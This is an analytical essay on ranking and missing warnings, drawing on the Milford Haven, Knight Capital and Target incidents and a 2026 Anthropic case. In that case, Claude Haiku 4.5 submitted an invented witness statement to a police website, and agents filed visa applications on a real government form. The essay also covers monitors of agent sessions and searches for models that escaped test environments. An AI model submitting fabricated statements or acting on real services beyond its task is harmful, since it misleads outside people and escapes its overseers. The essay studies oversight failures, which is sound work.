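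Red-teaming provides a more direct estimate, because the team knows how many times it made an agent misbehave and can count how many of those sessions the monitor flagged. That estimate applies to real misbehaviour only as far as the red team's cases resemble it. Random audits avoid this limitation, but if 20 million sessions contained 1,000 cases that the monitor had missed, people would have to read about 60,000 random sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one. OpenAI could have a second model read them instead, but that model might miss the same cases as the monitor.

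The timing of the checks also limits what a review can achieve. The monitor examines actions after an agent has taken them, although SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that faster processing could eventually allow checks beforehand. If an agent has already deleted a file or sent data outside the company, a reviewer can only limit the damage and help prevent the next case. The same alert would often be much more useful if it arrived a minute earlier.

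## Incidents in which warnings were missed or given the wrong priority

Records of ordinary working days contain too few disasters to show whether a better ranking would have prevented one, but investigators of a major incident reconstruct which warnings appeared beforehand, who received them and what those people did.

### A refinery with 275 alarms in 11 minutes

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted Texaco's oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff shut down most of the plant but kept running the catalytic cracker, which turns heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. The outlet valve on one of its vessels had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open, so the operators kept pumping liquid into a vessel that could not empty. The liquid overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and filled a drum there until a corroded pipe broke. About 20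 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its full report in 1997. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on, or one every 2.4 seconds. The control system ranked its alarms, but 87% of the 2,040 it could raise were high priority. If the 275 alarms had the same mix, about 239 were high priority, so the ranking hardly helped the operators choose between them. Warnings of the rising liquid were lost among the other alarms.

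Impact ranking would probably have helped, because engineers could have worked out years earlier that an overfull flare drum was among the most dangerous conditions in the unit. But it might not have been enough. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists the false valve reading, screens that gave no overview of the process, and a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed. An operator who noticed the right alarm would still have had to work out why the drum was filling.

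HSE also concluded that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. A shutdown would have made most of the alarms irrelevant. A refinery could adopt a rule that operators shut a unit down once alarms arrive faster than they can read them.

### The industrial rule on alarm priority

A summary by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) concludes that a plant should document the operator's response to each alarm and limit the number of alarms to what one operator can monitor. Later industry guidance is more specific. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association published its alarm systems guide, Publication 191, in 1999, and the International Society of Automation published standard 18.2 in 2009. Both base an alarm's priority on the consequence of failing to respond and the time available to respond. A condition that requires no operator response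 should not raise an alarm.

A plant might apply the rule like this:

| Consequence if nobody responds | More than 30 minutes to respond | 10 to 30 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor loss of product | Low | Low | Medium |
| Damage to equipment | Low | Medium | High |
| Serious injury or explosion | Medium | High | High |

The guidance suggests giving about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. With that mix, about 14 of the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have been high priority. Two people could perhaps have handled those, although a real emergency probably sets off more than the usual share of high-priority alarms.

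The priority score divides the saving by the time a review takes but ignores deadlines, so it would be useful to add the time left to respond. Suppose dealing with alarm X would save £12,000 and can wait two hours, while dealing with alarm Y would save £5,000 but only if it is done within ten minutes. Each takes ten minutes. X has the higher score, at £1,200 a minute against £500, but an operator who starts with X will miss the deadline for Y and save only £12,000, instead of the £17,000 she would save by starting with Y.

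The rule leaves out the probability that an alarm is real. A faulty sensor on a dangerous vessel can therefore keep raising high-priority alarms, and operators may learn to ignore it. Engineers also usually set each alarm's priority separately and for normal operation. In an emergency, one stuck valve can set off dozens of alarms, and operators need the control system to group them under their common cause.

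### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. In late July 2012 it installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that switched Power Peg on.

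According to an October 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the order router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them when they arrived. Once trading began, the eighth server sent orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

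Detection worked here, since the fault itself produced the emails. But no ranking of Knight's alerts could have helped, because the emails were never in a queue that anyone had to check. If they had been, a ranking based on their wording might have put them near the bottom, since a "disabled" old function seems harmless. A ranking by decision impact could have used other facts Knight had that morning: the emails concerned a system that could send orders to the market by itself, engineers had just changed that system, and 89 minutes remained to fix it at almost no cost. Grouping would also have turned the 97 emails into one item.

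The emails could still have helped Knight's staff diagnose the fault after 9:30, but the staff did not use them for this. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then developed the same fault. Knight also had a tool that displayed its trading positions, but it raised no automatic alerts, so somebody had to watch it.

### Target's top-priority malware alerts

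In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target. They entered its network with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor and installed malware on the tills. In March 2014, the majority staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee published an analysis of the theft, relying largely on press reports for their account of the warnings.

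According to that account, Target's intrusion detection software raised alerts on 30 November, when the thieves installed a program to send out the card data, and again on 2 December, when they updated it. The alerts had the software's highest severity rating. Monitoring staff in Bangalore saw them and told Target's security centre in Minneapolis, which did not stop the attack. The thieves began moving data out on 2 December. Target removed most of the malware on 15 December, three days after the US Justice Department contacted the company about it.

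The alerts had therefore already been ranked in the top severity class, but a fuller ranking might have separated them from other alerts in that class. Target's antivirus software had reportedly detected suspicious activity on the same server around 28 November. Suppose 5% of top-severity alerts are real, and a second warning about the same server is ten times as likely when the attack is real as when it isn't. The second warning would raise the probability of a real attack to about 34% and multiply the priority score by almost seven. Security centres now commonly combine evidence this way.

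Target said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. If so, reviewers saw the alerts and misjudged them. Ranking the alerts better could not have corrected that, although showing the antivirus warning alongside them might have. Target had also reportedly turned off a feature that would have deleted the malware automatically. That is understandable, since automatic deletion could break a till in the busiest shopping week of the year. Isolating the server until staff had investigated it might have been a less disruptive precaution.

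### The false tip to Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented witness statement to a police website about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) counts this among cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic had instructed the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

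Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, during a review of old test transcripts. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), nothing at Anthropic had caught it before then. This was therefore a detection failure, and ranking Anthropic's alerts differently would have made no difference.

The monitors Anthropic is known to have run that summer targeted other problems. In August, Anthropic described automated searches for models that had escaped from test environments or exploited mistakes in their configuration. These searches would not have flagged a model just for being on live websites where Anthropic had deliberately sent it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published 19 days before it found the tip, reports a much wider search for break-ins. If that search covered this transcript,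 it should have flagged the web address, but the review of flagged transcripts focused on incidents as serious as a break-in and would probably have passed over a false statement in a form.

The ranking of tests affected how long the discovery took. Novaknown reports that the review began with cybersecurity tests in July and reached "lower-risk" tests, including this one, last. Starting with the cybersecurity tests was reasonable and quickly revealed break-ins at three organisations. But a team that works through whole categories in order of expected severity learns nothing about the last category until the end. Random audits of every category from the start would probably have missed this tip, though they might have revealed that models were submitting forms on real websites.

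Impact ranking could have helped more after 28 September. Anthropic ended the test that day but didn't tell the police until 7 October, according to the police, or 8 October, according to its own report. It says it told them as soon as its technical review was complete. But the police didn't need a complete review to avoid acting on a false statement. A phone call would have taken a few minutes, so ranking tasks by the harm they could prevent per minute of work would have put that call first.

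The tip did little damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Bot Mutiny reports that they still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The spam filter correctly stopped this false tip, but if it did so because the name and contact fields were blank, it could also hide a real witness's anonymous tip.

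### Minor anomalies as early signs

Many safety engineers object to ranking by impact because an anomaly that does no harm today may be an early sign of a serious fault. All four incidents had earlier signs of some kind.

| Incident | Earlier sign | Time before the main harm | Did the sign and the harm have the same cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milford Haven | More liquid entering a vessel than leaving it | Hours | Yes |
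| Knight Capital | Emails about an unused function | Up to 89 minutes | Yes |
| Target | Antivirus warning about a server | About four days | Probably |
| Anthropic | An unwanted visa application | About two months | Uncertain |

The liquid building up in a closed vessel at Milford Haven was an obvious danger, and the malware in Target's payment network was nearly as obvious. A reasonable impact ranking would have put both near the top, so these incidents aren't evidence against ranking by impact.

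Knight's emails fit the objection better, because each one was a trivial error message on its own. But they mattered because Knight had to decide that same morning whether to start trading with the new software. A ranking that counted only orders already sent would have missed the emails, while one that included this decision could have put them first.

The Anthropic case is the closest match. Novaknown, citing press reports, writes that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. All were incomplete and the department processed none, so the May application changed no decision. But noticing it and blocking agents from submitting forms on live websites would have prevented the false tip in July and the 19 applications in August.

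A narrower repair might not have prevented the Philadelphia tip. Anthropic explains that in some tests Claude was supposed to stop before the last step, but submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. Telling the model which button was final would have fixed that problem, but in Philadelphia the instructions allowed it to submit forms. How useful an early sign is therefore depends on whether people look for the general fault behind it, which in this case was that agents could send anything to real organisations.

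In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, estimated that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many companies concluded that reducing small accidents would prevent large ones. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on minor injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker found that BP had mistaken its falling injury rate for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. Trips and cuts have different causes from explosions, so counting them is a poor way to judge the risk of an explosion. A small leak or a faulty level gauge would have been a much better sign of that risk.

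### Warnings that led to nothing

Investigators work backwards from a disaster, so they nearly always find warnings. They seldom count how often similar warnings appeared when nothing was wrong, and without that count nobody can tell how much attention a warning deserved.

The SEC order gives the number of Knight's emails on the morning of the failure but not on ordinary mornings. Suppose, using invented figures, that the order router has a serious fault on 1 morning in 2,000, that such a fault always produces emails like these, and that a check would always find it in time. The amount at stake is $7.5 million, about what Knight lost in October 2011 when it mistakenly traded on test data.

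| Share of ordinary mornings with such emails | Chance that the emails mean a serious fault | Expected saving from checking |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05% | $3,750 |
| 1 in 20 | 1% | $74,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | $2.5 million |

The value of reading the emails varies more than 600-fold depending on how often such emails came, which the order doesn't state. If they came every morning, ignoring them was an ordinary and fairly sensible habit. But even the low estimate of $3,750 is far more than an hour of an engineer's time costs, so on these figures Knight should have tested the router before every opening, with or without emails. Using the actual loss of $460 million would make the case for checking look much stronger, but nobody at Knight knew that figure at 8:01.

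Any judgement of Target's security team depends on how many top-severity alerts it received that month. If it received 1,000 and wrongly dismissed only those about this attack, it was right more than 99% of the time. If it received five, dismissing them was reckless. The Senate analysis does not settle which number is closer to the truth.

Anthropic's search for break-ins is one of the few cases with a published count, which comes to one serious incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Millions of harmless transcripts contained a web address that should not have been there, so people could overlook the one in a break-in transcript even though anyone who read only that transcript would notice it.

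Knowing an outcome also makes it seem to have been more likely. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known historical conflict. Those who were told how it ended judged that ending more likely than those who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. The same difficulty faces investigators who rate the importance of an old warning and anyone who asks whether impact ranking would have caught it. The estimates for Milford Haven, Knight and Target are therefore probably too favourable to ranking.

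Hindsight can also make a fix look more effective than it is. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic built tools that blocked every case from its October report in the company's tests. But Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is little evidence of how many new kinds of misbehaviour the tools would miss or how many harmless actions they would block. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.
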